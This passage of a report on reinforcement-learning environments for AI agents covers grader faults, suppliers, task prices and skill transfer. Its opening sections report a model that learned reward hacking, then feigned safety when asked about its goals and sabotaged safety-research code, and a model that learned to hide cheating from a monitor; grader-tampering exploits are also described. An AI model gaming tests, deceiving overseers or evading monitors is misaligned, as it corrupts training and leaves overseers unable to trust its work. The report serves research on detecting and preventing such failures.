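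The model's behaviour on tests of other misconduct worsened at about the point in training when it began to cheat, although the researchers had not trained it to deceive or cause harm. It cooperated with fictional criminals and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned privately about appearing safer than it was in roughly half of its answers. In another test, the model worked on code for Anthropic's safety research, including a tool for detecting cheating. In 12% of attempts, it tried to sabotage the work.

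Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training on chatbot-style conversations. This made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so testing it only in conversation would have missed the problem.

Three measures worked better. Preventing the model from cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour. Safety training that covered a wider range of situations reduced it. The third measure, which Anthropic calls inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during RL that exploiting the tests was acceptable. Changing one line of the instructions in this way reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts.

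This result suggests an explanation. In the text that models first learn from, people who cheat often do other bad things. When RL rewards a model for cheating against the user's wishes, it may strengthen that whole pattern. If the instructions permit the exploit, using it no longer resembles misconduct, so RL reinforces the pattern less. However, inoculation doesn't repair the grader, and a model that exploits the tests still fails to learn the skill.

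The experiment shows that cheating in realistic training environments can cause broader harm. Anthropic chose vulnerable environments and told the model about the exploits in advance, so the results don't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Defences and their limits

A basic defence is to hide the tests, as SWE-bench does, so the model can't write code that handles only the tested cases. However, hidden tests are fair only if the instruction and the files reveal everything the tests require. In OpenAI's example, a visible test would have revealed the missing function name. A builder can make the requirements clearer by showing the model some tests, while hiding others that check the same behaviour with different inputs. If an attempt passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, the builder has a reason to read the transcript.

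Hiding the tests doesn't help if the model's code can interfere with the program that runs them. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The graders ran the tests in a container that the model or its code could alter, then accepted the output as valid. Reflection moves the code changes to a separate copy before testing, which guards against this interference.

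Isolation must also keep the model from finding existing solutions, which is why Reflection deletes a repository's later history. Cutting off the internet prevents the model from finding solutions online, but it would make many office tasks unrealistic. Dong and colleagues recommend restricting a simulated workplace to approved sites and, when a task needs the live web, recording which sources the model retrieves.

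In an adversarial review, a person or a model tries to defeat the grader before it is used in training. Zhang and colleagues use two kinds of attempt: near misses, which differ from a correct solution in one important respect and should fail, and equivalents, which look different but should pass. For the expense report, a near miss might claim the right total but attach the wrong receipt, and an equivalent might list the same expenses in another order. On some benchmarks, they also delete one check from the grader to see whether any attempt reveals that it is missing. If none does, the attempts don't test that check.

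AI reviewers can produce many such attempts, but someone has to check their complaints. For Agents' Last Exam, Zhang and colleagues' AI auditor reported 723 suspected faults. A second AI agent tried to refute them, and 158 remained. The team then tested 70 of these against the real graders, confirming 36 and refuting 2. Most of the rest were inconclusive because even the reference solution didn't get full marks in the team's set-up.

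Builders can also look for false fails by checking whether different attempts fail in the same way. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, four attempts agreed on an area that differed from the reference answer. The reference answer turned out to be correct, and the models were not at fault either. The program that produced the answer had repaired a self-intersecting shape before measuring it, but the program that graded the attempts had not. A builder who trusted the majority would have replaced a correct answer.

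Because reviewers can't predict every exploit, laboratories also monitor transcripts during training. A model judge reads what the model did, and often its reasoning, and flags passing attempts that look dishonest. The judge needs a complete record. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from their transcripts, one model judge detected 8 wrongly failed attempts instead of 14, and the other detected 6 instead of 10. A monitor looking for wrongly passed attempts would probably also detect fewer of them if the record were incomplete.

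Using the monitor's verdict as part of the reward can teach a model to hide its cheating. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that penalising a model for reasoning openly about cheating reduced such reasoning, but that with enough training the model learned to cheat without mentioning it, because training favoured cheating that the monitor could not detect. A laboratory can avoid some of this pressure by using flagged transcripts to find and repair faulty tasks while leaving the model's reasoning out of the score.

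## Who builds environments and what they cost

Catching grading errors takes hours of expert work on each task, so the quality of a laboratory's tasks depends partly on who makes them and what the laboratory will pay. Laboratories build some environments themselves and buy others from specialist start-ups and from firms that hire out experts. They sometimes also work with the makers of office software. Most suppliers are private companies. Their revenue figures are usually unaudited claims or come from unnamed sources, and rarely separate revenue from environments from revenue for other training data.

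### The suppliers

One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories had recently brought "substantially more" of the work in-house. This saves them the supplier's profit margin, keeps their training priorities secret, and suits tasks in AI research, where their own staff are the experts. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI was building its own human-data team in January 2026 to rely less on outside firms. Google also has the advantage of owning products such as Docs and Sheets, so it doesn't need to copy them.

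Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 start-ups selling environments, almost all at an early stage, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Mechanize specialises in software engineering. Bespoke Labs builds simulated companies with codebases, support tickets, email and Slack threads, and had raised $40 million by July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Plato pays professionals to recreate their own jobs in fields such as accounting and customer support. It raised $16 million in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

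A successful supplier can be very small. Halluminate, which simulates financial work, had nine employees when it raised $30 million in October 2026, according to *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026). Chief executive Jerry Wu says that it is profitable and sells to four of the top five American laboratories with closed models. He puts its unaudited annualised revenue, the latest quarter's sales multiplied by four, in the "mid-eight figures", or perhaps $50 million.

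Surge AI, Mercor, Turing and Scale AI supply expert labour on a much larger scale. They used to sell mainly human-labelled data and now sell environments too. One founder told Barber and Denain that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a project faster than a laboratory could hire. Kourabi and Patel estimate Surge's annual revenue at close to $1 billion. Scale's revenue was more than $1.4 billion in 2024. Several laboratories largely stopped buying from Scale after Meta absorbed most of the company, because they didn't want Meta to see what data they needed. Scale says nearly half of its new data-training projects now involve RL environments.

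Mercor's finances are the best documented. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that develop foundation models, and it paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026) relays these figures in Chinese from the news site The Information, which described a financial document. The better-known figure of $2 billion is June's revenue multiplied by 12, before Mercor pays contractors. Revenue for the full half-year works out to about $1.2 billion a year.

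In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds copies of applications such as Excel, Salesforce and Slack, for an undisclosed sum. Lazarus (2026) explains in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* that Mercor's experts already wrote tasks and rubrics, while Deeptune built the applications in which models attempt the tasks. In November, Mercor raised another $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

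Laboratories that share training plans with a supplier also risk having them stolen. In March, hackers took an estimated four terabytes of data from Mercor, including records of how Meta builds its RL pipelines. Kannegieter writes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days and had not resumed them by July. Foody nevertheless told Lazarus that every frontier laboratory had expanded its work with Mercor since the breach, which can be true only if he didn't count Meta.

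Software companies know their own products better than anyone who copies them. Barber and Denain point to partnerships between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and between OpenAI and the commerce companies Shopify and Stripe. They think these partners probably help make environments or tasks, but the details are not public. Other companies resist AI agents. Amazon, for example, blocks most of them from its site and has sued Perplexity over its shopping agent.

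Company records are valuable too, because builders can turn them into realistic tasks. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are acquiring defunct start-ups just for their private code repositories. According to Stanciuc, the training company micro1 said in October 2026 that it would spend $1 billion on company data for practice environments.

No one has published the laboratories' total spending on environments. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year, but this doesn't show that it spent the money. Barber and Denain compare this figure with OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026, about $19 billion, of which $1 billion would be about 5%.

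### What buyers pay

The most useful prices come from Barber and Denain's 18 interviewees and from Kourabi and Patel, who supplied the figure for website copies.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Most tasks | $200–$2,000 each |
| An especially complex software task | up to $20,000, rarely |
| A copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
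| A contract with one supplier | often six or seven figures per quarter |

A copy of an application can be cheap per task if it supports enough tasks. If a builder writes 500 tasks for a $300,000 copy of Slack, the copy adds $600 to the cost of each task. A $20,000 website with 200 tasks adds $100 per task.

At $100 an hour, the usual price of a task would cover 2 to 20 hours of work. The experts who wrote Google DeepMind's professional tasks spent three to eight hours on each, which would cost $300–$800 at that rate, not counting the second expert's review. Mechanize's method is more expensive. A week's work by an engineer on its advertised base salary of $350,000 costs about $6,700, so the company presumably charges more than the usual price or sells the same task more than once.

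Developers can't pay these prices for every task in a large training run. Reflection trained on just under a million tasks, which would have cost nearly $200 million even at $200 each. At that scale, a developer has to get most tasks more cheaply, for example by generating them automatically.

### The argument for expensive tasks

Mechanize argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) that laboratories should pay more for tasks because they spend so much computing power on each one. It points to the growing length of rollouts. Transcripts on SWE-bench Verified averaged about 20,000 tokens, and in Mechanize's experience the newest training tasks averaged about 100,000 in August 2025. Epoch AI had found that transcripts were growing about fivefold a year, so Mechanize expected the average to reach half a million tokens within a year.

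They priced these tokens at $15 per million, which xAI charged outside developers for text generated by its Grok 4 model. Their reasoning was that a laboratory could sell the same computing power to customers at that price if it didn't use it for training. They assumed 64 rollouts per task, as in their account of DeepSeek-R1's training:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 rollouts = $480

Laboratories also reuse tasks in research and in later training runs. Five uses bring the computing cost to $2,400 per task. At the 100,000 tokens typical of August 2025, five uses would cost $480, which matches the claim that paying much less than about $500 for a task was already inefficient.

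The next step in the argument is that good tasks and computing power are complementary, so saving on one wastes the other. Erdil and colleagues compare a $100 task that uses $2,400 of computing power to cheap tyres on a Ferrari. A simple formula shows when this holds:

cost per sound task = (price of a task + computing cost) / share of tasks that are sound

Suppose half of the tasks sold at $100 are sound, compared with 80% of those sold at $1,000. These shares are invented for illustration.

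| Computing cost per task | Cost per sound task, buying at $100 | Cost per sound task, buying at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | $5,000 | $4,250 |
| $200 | $600 | $1,500 |

The expensive tasks are the better purchase only if the computing cost is above $1,400. The formula leaves out two things. If no attempt ever passes a broken task, the laboratory can drop it after its first use, which wastes $480 rather than $2,400. A task that rewards wrong work does harm beyond the computing power it wastes, because it makes the model worse.

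### How much computing power a task really uses

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees that high spending on environments is justified but estimates a lower computing cost. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, he suggests that a long rollout costs $0.10 to $1 and that each task needs 100 to 1,000 rollouts, for a total of $10 to $1,000 per task. Mechanize assumes 64 rollouts per use and five uses, or 320 rollouts, which is within his range. The estimates differ because Mechanize puts the cost of one rollout at $7.50.

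Greenblatt gives two reasons for his lower figure. First, laboratories train on many smaller tasks as well as the hardest ones, and many tasks don't need much reasoning. Second, the prices developers pay include a mark-up over the cost of computing power, which he thinks could easily account for a factor of three. Mechanize would answer that the selling price is the right measure, since a laboratory gives up that revenue when it trains. But this holds only if customers would have bought the extra capacity at full price.

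The number of uses is uncertain too. In Mechanize's 2026 staff discussion, Erdil mentions a couple of uses in a single RL run, where too much repetition would keep the model from learning to generalise. The five uses in the 2025 calculation covered several runs, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict, but a task that a laboratory uses in only one run would cost much less.

| Assumptions | Computing cost per task |
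|---|---|
| Mechanize's original calculation | $2,400 |
| Two uses instead of five | $960 |
| Five uses, at a third of the token price | $800 |
| Two uses, at a third of the token price | $320 |
| Greenblatt's range | $10–$1,000 |

Reflection's training run suggests that the average cost is low. The run included more than 100 million attempts over four weeks, or about 100 per task. At $7.50 per attempt, it would have cost more than $750 million, which seems implausibly high for four weeks of training. At Greenblatt's prices, the total would have been $10 million to $100 million.

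For the hardest tasks, however, Mechanize's figure of $480 may be too low. At the prices developers pay, 64 attempts at one of the Android programming tasks can cost more than $3,000. Paying a lot for a task therefore makes most sense when the work is long and difficult, and the argument is much weaker for the short tasks that make up the rest of a training run.

### The price forecast a year later

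Erdil and colleagues predicted in August 2025 that labs would prefer quality to quantity within about a year. They expected tasks for flagship models to cost "a few thousand dollars" each. In the prices Barber and Denain gathered in early 2026, only the top of the usual range was close to that figure.

In Mechanize's 2026 discussion, Yang says that laboratories buy training tasks cheaply in bulk and pay more for evaluations, which also counts against the forecast. Erdil again uses the comparison with an expensive car, this time to explain why evaluations are worth the money. A laboratory may have hundreds of unreleased versions of a model to compare, and may run each evaluation task dozens of times per version to reduce noise.

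The forecast seems to have been wrong about the typical training task so far, though it may have been right about the most difficult ones. At $2,000 per task, Halluminate would have to sell about 25,000 tasks a year to earn the revenue it claims. That is a lot for nine employees, even with many outside experts, so some suppliers may be charging much more. But Halluminate doesn't publish its prices, and its revenue may include other products.

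Greenblatt had expected spending on environments to be closer to a tenth of spending on RL compute than equal to it. He argued that labs can buy more chips from an established industry, but that good environments are hard to produce in greater numbers quickly.

### Why more experts don't easily produce more good tasks

Barber and Denain's interviewees described the same difficulty. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling up "the number one bottleneck", and said finding experts is fairly easy but managing them and checking their work is hard. Another said the only limit on the company's revenue was how fast it could produce tasks of the required quality. According to Lazarus, Mercor's network includes more than five million experts, so a shortage of applicants is probably not the main problem.

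Every task an expert writes also needs a reviewer. If a review takes two hours, a supplier that produces 1,000 tasks a week needs 50 full-time reviewers. They have to know the field and be good at noticing unfair graders, and someone has to check that they apply the same standards. If the supplier promotes its best task writers to reviewers, it loses some of its output.

Contractors also have less reason than permanent employees to care whether a task works. A researcher asked Barber and Denain how a buyer could be sure that contractors weren't just using language models to write the tasks. A contractor who does this can submit more work, but may pass on the model's mistakes without noticing them. Kannegieter reports that Mercor paid its contractors more than $1.5 million a day in spring 2026. At $100 an hour, that would be more than 15,000 hours of work to supervise every day.

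Suppliers also pay to run AI models that do part of this work. According to PYMNTS, Foody says Mercor spends three times as much on running models as on employees' salaries, though that comparison presumably leaves out contractors.

Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, often as their first customer, in the hope that competition will lower prices. To limit the extra work of managing so many suppliers, Anthropic requires most of them to build on specified software frameworks and runs a platform for dealing with them.

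### Why tasks lose their value

Laboratories drop tasks that a model passes too often. A task that challenges one model may be too easy to train the next, and the supplier must then produce a harder one. A copy of an application stays useful longer because a builder can write new tasks for it. Kourabi and Patel say that laboratories buy copies of websites once and reuse them for later models.

Wu calls this pressure the "Moore's law of environments", after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He told Shao that the complexity of Halluminate's environments has to roughly double every six to eight months to keep challenging frontier models. By complexity he means longer attempts, harder reasoning or more files. If it doubles every d months, then after t months:

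complexity = starting complexity × 2^(t/d)

Over two years, this means environments become 8 to 16 times as complex. If the price rose in proportion, a $1,000 task would be replaced by one costing $8,000 to $16,000.

The cost doesn't have to rise that fast. Halluminate's August 2026 benchmark simulates the checks a buyer makes before acquiring a company. One task involves 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, and the model has to follow the latest terms of the deal as they change. A builder could add another 160 files quite cheaply with a model's help, but making sure that none of them accidentally changes the correct answer is the expensive part.

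Wu bases his estimate on experience and has published no measurements. He also describes the ability to keep producing this complexity as Halluminate's main asset, so the claim helps promote the company. The best of seven frontier models averaged 51% on Halluminate's benchmark of 88 tasks, so people could still make tasks hard enough in August 2026, though the result doesn't show how quickly they will have to make them harder.

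### Selling the same task to several laboratories

A supplier that expects a task to lose its value has a reason to sell it soon and to many buyers. The newsletter ChinaTalk points out that selling another copy costs almost nothing. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs about four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one, which is roughly what a supplier would charge if it otherwise expected four or five buyers. A task that sells for $1,000 non-exclusively would cost $4,000 to $5,000 as an exclusive, so part of the variation in reported prices may come from the terms of sale rather than the quality of the work.

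Exclusivity also keeps a laboratory's methods from its competitors. ChinaTalk says Chinese laboratories have reportedly bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know those products work. This saves them from wasting rollouts on faulty graders. Even after an exclusive sale, the supplier can avoid its earlier mistakes when it builds a similar environment for another customer.

Forbes reported that China's six largest AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a Bosnian account of the investigation, attributes the figure to industry sources. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that the figure covers data services in general and that no source gives a separate figure for RL environments.

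ChinaTalk identified at least nine American suppliers with Chinese customers. It relays a report that one of them, AfterQuery, gets half of its $100 million in annual revenue from China. It also obtained data that it says shows Mercor selling software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Kourabi and Patel think Surge sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to such environments contributed greatly to Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. They give no measurement that separates this contribution from other improvements.

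The size of Mercor's Chinese business is in dispute. Forbes put it at 2% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to ChinaTalk. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that in December, after the founders of micro1 and Scale AI criticised these sales, Mercor's chief executive confirmed that it had Chinese customers but said they provided less than 1% of revenue. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cites two unnamed people who say the company plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win business from Chinese model developers.

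## Whether skills learned in simulation carry over to other work

A $300,000 copy of Slack is worth the price if practising in it makes a model better at office work in general, not just at using that copy. Published experiments give fairly good evidence that skills learned in simulation carry over to new tasks and to similar software. The evidence is weaker for less similar work, and several experiments found that training made a model worse at something else.

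### Four distances

Suppose a laboratory trains a model to file expense reports in one simulated accounting application. The skill might carry over to other work at four levels of similarity to those tasks, and showing that it does requires a different kind of evidence at each level.

| Distance | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks in the same environment | Another employee's trip, in the same application | Scores on tasks the laboratory kept out of training |
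| New environments in the same field | Another company's accounting application and travel policy | Scores in applications that don't appear in training |
| Other fields | Repairing code, or answering customers | Scores in those fields, compared with a model trained on other data |
| Paid work outside any simulation | A real company's receipts and accounts department | Whether clients accept the work, from models with and without the training |

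The comparison with other data matters because almost any further training can raise a model's scores. Suppose the model passes 20% of a set of legal tasks before training on expense reports and 28% afterwards. If it reaches 26% after an equal amount of training on mathematics problems instead, only 2 of the 8 points are specific to the expense reports. The other 6 might come from practice at reasoning for longer, or from learning to give answers in the expected format.

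Claims that RL "generalises" often concern transfer between similar tasks. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study at Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between transfer from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay and transfer from shopping to mathematics. They write that much of the published evidence is of the first kind.

### Surge AI's simulated support desk

Surge AI, which sells environments, published one of the more detailed tests of transfer in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a simulated customer support department at an invented online shop for computer parts. The simulation holds more than 2,500 entities of 14 types, such as customers, orders, products, warranties and support tickets, and the model works with them through 23 tools. To answer one question from a customer, the model may have to follow links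 between an order, the compatibility rules for its parts and a current promotion.

The data is deliberately untidy. Some timestamps conflict, some records are incomplete, and the search tool returns at most ten results without indicating when there are more. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find all of November's orders for a product. The search returned ten orders, the earliest from 18 November, and the model reported them as the full list. Claude Opus 4.6, the best frontier model Surge tested, passed 30.8% of tasks in the current version of the task set.

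Surge trained Z.ai's 357-billion-parameter model GLM 4.6. It randomly split the tasks into 1,000 for training and 150 for testing. The model went through the training tasks once, making 16 attempts at each, and a model judge marked each final response against a rubric written by experts. Surge then updated the weights with a modified form of GRPO, using the share of rubric items satisfied as the reward. In testing, a response passed a Corecraft task only if it satisfied every rubric item.

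| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Corecraft tasks kept out of training | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service for a shop) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| BFCL Simple (calling one software function) | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL Parallel (calling several functions at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks across 32 applications) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The 11-point gain on Corecraft shows transfer to new tasks in the same environment. τ²-Bench Retail is a different simulation in a similar field, so the gain there shows somewhat broader transfer. Toolathlon tests broader transfer still, with tasks such as managing servers and marking students' assignments. Surge ran Toolathlon's 108 tasks three times, and the number the model solved every time rose from 10 to 19 after training. The gain was uneven, and the trained model still passed only about 8% of attempts at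 tasks in the note-taking application Notion, though there were only four such tasks.

Mehta and colleagues think that varied tasks, expert rubrics and realistic workflows produced the transfer. Their experiment can't test this, because they did not train the same model on anything else. They list a comparison with simplified versions of the environment as future work. The model also became more persistent, averaging 33 turns per Toolathlon task, up from 28. Practice on any long task, realistic or not, might have taught it to keep checking its work.

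### Whether realism is what helps

The Meta study tested cheaper environments and reached a different conclusion. Liu and colleagues used RL to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, in one of four text-based environments at a time, then tested it in the other three. These were a shopping site, a household, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box around a grid. In early experiments, scores in the unseen environments fell as the score in the trained environment rose, so the practical aim for this model was to limit this decline.

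The amount of information the model had to sift through at each step and the amount of planning a task required both fit the pattern of which environments did least damage. Realism did not explain this pattern. Training on Sokoban prepared the model better for the science laboratory than training in the household did, although the household tasks look far more like laboratory work.

Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, so the researchers changed one of the properties directly. They added small amounts of irrelevant detail to what the model saw during training, without changing the tasks, and its performance in the other environments consistently improved. Letting the model reason step by step during training also helped preserve its other abilities, even when it did not improve the score on the trained task.

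These results suggest another explanation for Surge's. Corecraft is realistic, but it also makes a model search thousands of records and carry out long sequences of dependent steps. If the amount of information and the need for planning produce most of the transfer, a laboratory could get it from invented settings that cost less to build. However, the Meta study used a small model and simple environments, and nobody has shown that the same holds for a frontier model doing office work.

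A more direct test of realism found a small advantage for training on real material. In *LegoEnv*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built business environments from real datasets and real descriptions of company workflows. They also made one version in which a language model invented the data and another in which it invented the goals. The model trained on the real material passed 30.3% of an outside set of business tasks, compared with 28.0% for the version with invented data and 27.3% for the one with invented goals. Each figure comes from a single training run, so part of the difference could be chance.

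### From code to mathematics and science

Coding practice seems to help with some work that involves no code. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built OpenSWE, a collection of 45,320 software environments based on real repositories. They had an existing model, GLM-4.7, attempt each task four times, and kept about 13,000 successful attempts from tasks it solved once or twice. They then trained two sizes of the older model Qwen2.5 to imitate those attempts, using supervised training and no RL.

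| Test | 32 billion parameters, before and after | 72 billion parameters, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 58.0% → 66.2% | 60.4% → 72.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.8% → 87.0% | 83.2% → 89.2% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 33.9% → 39.6% | 37.8% → 45.9% |
| SciBench (university science problems) | 18.5% → 23.3% | 20.3% → 25.0% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 59.1% → 60.5% | 74.3% → 77.1% |

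In their summary, Fu and colleagues report gains of up to 12 points in mathematics and 5 in science, although the larger model gained 8.1 on SuperGPQA. They attribute the gains to the planning and step-by-step inference that debugging requires. The small change on TriviaQA fits this explanation, since debugging teaches few facts about the world.

The mathematics scores might also have improved after learning to imitate any capable model's worked solutions, because the starting models were base models, which had learned to predict text but had not had the usual training to answer questions. Results on HumanEval, a test of short coding problems, also suggest that the scores measure more than skill. After training, the smaller model scored 90.5% and the larger one only 76.3%, although the larger one was better at repairing real repositories.

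In their one comparison with other training data, Fu and colleagues trained the same models on tasks from SWE-rebench, an older collection, and tested both versions on SWE-bench Verified. The smaller model scored 62.4% after training on OpenSWE and 50.2% after SWE-rebench. The larger model scored 66.0% and 63.4%. The choice of coding tasks therefore affects coding performance, particularly for the smaller model. The researchers report no mathematics scores for the models trained on SWE-rebench, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gains in mathematics.

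They also plotted how the coding score grew with training. It rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training steps:

score ≈ a + b × log(training steps)

The constants a and b are fitted to the results. Each doubling of the training steps adds about the same number of points. If going from 250 to 500 steps adds 3 points, the next 3 points take another 500 steps, and the 3 after that take another 1,000. The curve had not levelled off when training stopped.

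Two things limit what the curve can predict. The model went through its 13,000 training attempts five times in batches of 128, or about 508 steps. That is close to the end of the curve, so some of the rise may come from repeating tasks rather than from seeing new ones. The curve also measures only repairs to repositories, so it is unknown whether the gains in mathematics would keep growing with more coding data.

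### Single services and connected ones

*CompoWorld* (AllSpark Team, 2026) reports a stricter comparison, which tested whether models learn more from tasks that connect several applications. The team built 448 simulated services, such as email, calendars and databases, with 10,130 tools between them. A connected task typically uses five services, and the information needed in one comes from another. A model might look up overdue tickets in a database, find the required response in a manual and then email the customers.

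The team used supervised imitation to train two copies of the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one on 1,000 successful attempts at single-service tasks and the other on 1,000 successful attempts at connected tasks. Both sets of tasks came from the same number of environments. The team then tested both copies on AutomationBench, a set of 600 business workflows that run across several simulated applications.

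| Training | AutomationBench tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 10.33% (62 of 600) |
| 1,000 attempts at single-service tasks | 12.83% (77 of 600) |
| 1,000 attempts at connected tasks | 33.33% (200 of 600) |

The model completed 15 more tasks after training on single services, a difference that could be due to chance, and 138 more after training on connected services. On a banking support benchmark, it scored 10.65% without training, 9.62% after single-service training and 17.53% after connected-service training. Single-service training also slightly lowered its score on a planning benchmark.

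This comparison rules out the explanation that any 1,000 examples would have helped. But connected tasks differ from single-service ones in several ways. They tend to need more steps, so each example probably contains more text to learn from. They also look more like AutomationBench, which tests work across applications. The result therefore shows how much it helps to structure training tasks like the work itself.

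The model was also trained on successful attempts by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which passes 36.33% of AutomationBench. The trained model ended up just short of that score. After supervised training on 3,000 attempts, RL on another 1,000 tasks added only 1.2 points on average across eight benchmarks, and the team credits most of the model's improvement to the supervised stage. A frontier laboratory may have no stronger model to imitate, and in that case results from imitation are a poor guide to what RL would achieve.

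More examples did not always help. With 3,000 connected examples, the model scored 32.67% on AutomationBench, no better than with 1,000. On SkillsBench, which tests whether a model can use written instructions for particular jobs, its score fell from 45.1% with 1,000 examples to 40.9% with 3,000.

Jiang and colleagues made a broader comparison of the same kind. They trained one model separately on five sets of 2,229 successful attempts, one from their own business environments and one from each of four published collections. The same teacher produced all the attempts. They tested transfer to new software with AutomationBench, which shares no applications with their environments. The model passed 16.0% of the benchmark's tasks before this training, 15.8% to 21.5% after training on the published collections, and 29.5% after training on their own.

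On MCP-Mark, a benchmark of tasks using five other software services, the untrained model scored 42.5%, and the versions trained on each of the five collections scored between 59.1% and 72.4%. A collection that adds nothing on one outside test can therefore add a lot on another, and a seller can make almost any collection look good or bad by choosing which test to report. Jiang and colleagues built the best-performing collection themselves, and the collections differed in the length of the attempts as well as in the tasks.

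Xu and colleagues also report on WorkBorne, a project that compared two ways of expanding a training set. One used a wider range of source materials, and the other created more steps of work from each set of materials. The wider range gave better results with 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 examples, but the two were about equal with 8,000.

### Gains that stay in the training tasks

A rising reward during RL doesn't mean that a model is still getting better at other work. Jiang and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3.8-27B, which had served as the teacher in their other experiments. Its pass rate on AutomationBench rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% within 40 steps and then stayed in that range, while the reward on the training tasks kept climbing. Even the early gain was mostly within the range of chance.

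Training can also teach habits that hurt performance on other tasks. Every request in these environments required the model to change something, such as a record or a message. After supervised training, two models scored five and eight points lower on a test of recognising when not to call a tool. One of them also dropped from 63.3% to 54.1% on conversations with several turns. In the expense-report example, a builder could reduce unnecessary tool calls by including some requests that the model should refuse or leave alone, such as a claim that a colleague has already filed.

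### Changed tools and interfaces

A model can also come to depend on the particular tools it practised with. Suppose the simulated accounting application always has a tool called "submit_report". A model that reads the tool's description and one that has memorised its name will get the same reward, so training doesn't favour reading the description. If a customer's application calls the tool "send_for_approval", only the model that reads descriptions will be able to use it.

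*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) tested whether skills carry over by renaming the available actions after supervised training. The trained models kept calling the old names, even after receiving feedback that those actions were invalid. Models without this training almost never did. According to *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), the longer models train, the worse they handle misleading or missing tool names. RL caused less of this decline than supervised training, probably because models lose reward during RL when they call the wrong tool.

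Skills learned through RL can still fail to carry over to unfamiliar tool interfaces. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), RL across seven versions of a tool interface improved scores by 3.0 points on the versions used in training but by only 0.3 points on others. Transfer to new subject areas was better. On two kinds of task in areas left out of training, RL kept 65% of its gain on one and 71% on the other, compared with 43% and 67% for supervised training.

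Skills may also fail to carry over between harnesses, which are the prompts, tools and control programs that connect a model to its work. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from a developer of coding models, warns that reinforcement learning with a single harness often teaches a model to solve tasks only under that harness's conventions. For example, a model may write commands in a format that another harness can't read. The developer therefore trains with several harnesses that use different formats.

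*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) reports that one coding model scored 57.6% on SWE-bench Verified with the tools it had trained with, and 52.8% without them. Some of that 4.8-point difference exists because the tools are useful in themselves, since a model trained without them gained 2.0 points when given them. The remaining 2.8 points are a rough estimate of how much the first model had come to depend on its tools.

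Testing a new harness with an old model can also lead a company to reject a better harness. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) shows that a new harness can lower the result of a model trained for the old harness, while raising the best result a model could achieve after training.

A model that scores poorly outside the simulation may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but struggle with unfamiliar tools. Letting it practise briefly with the new tools, on tasks unrelated to the test, would help to distinguish the two. If its score then recovers, the skill had carried over. A laboratory that builds both the environment and the product can use the same tools in each, as Cursor does, so a good score in the product may not show that the skill would carry over to unfamiliar tools.

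### From short tasks to long ones

If short tasks taught models to do long ones, laboratories could spend much less on building and grading long tasks. Practice on short tasks should help with long ones to some extent. Suppose a job has eight linked steps, and a model gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others. It will finish the whole job 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of the time. If practice on single steps raises its success rate on each to 90%, it will finish about 43% of the time without having learned anything about long work. But a long job also requires skills that no single step teaches, such as remembering an early decision or noticing that a figure has gone out of date, and a model that lacks them will finish less than 43% of the time.

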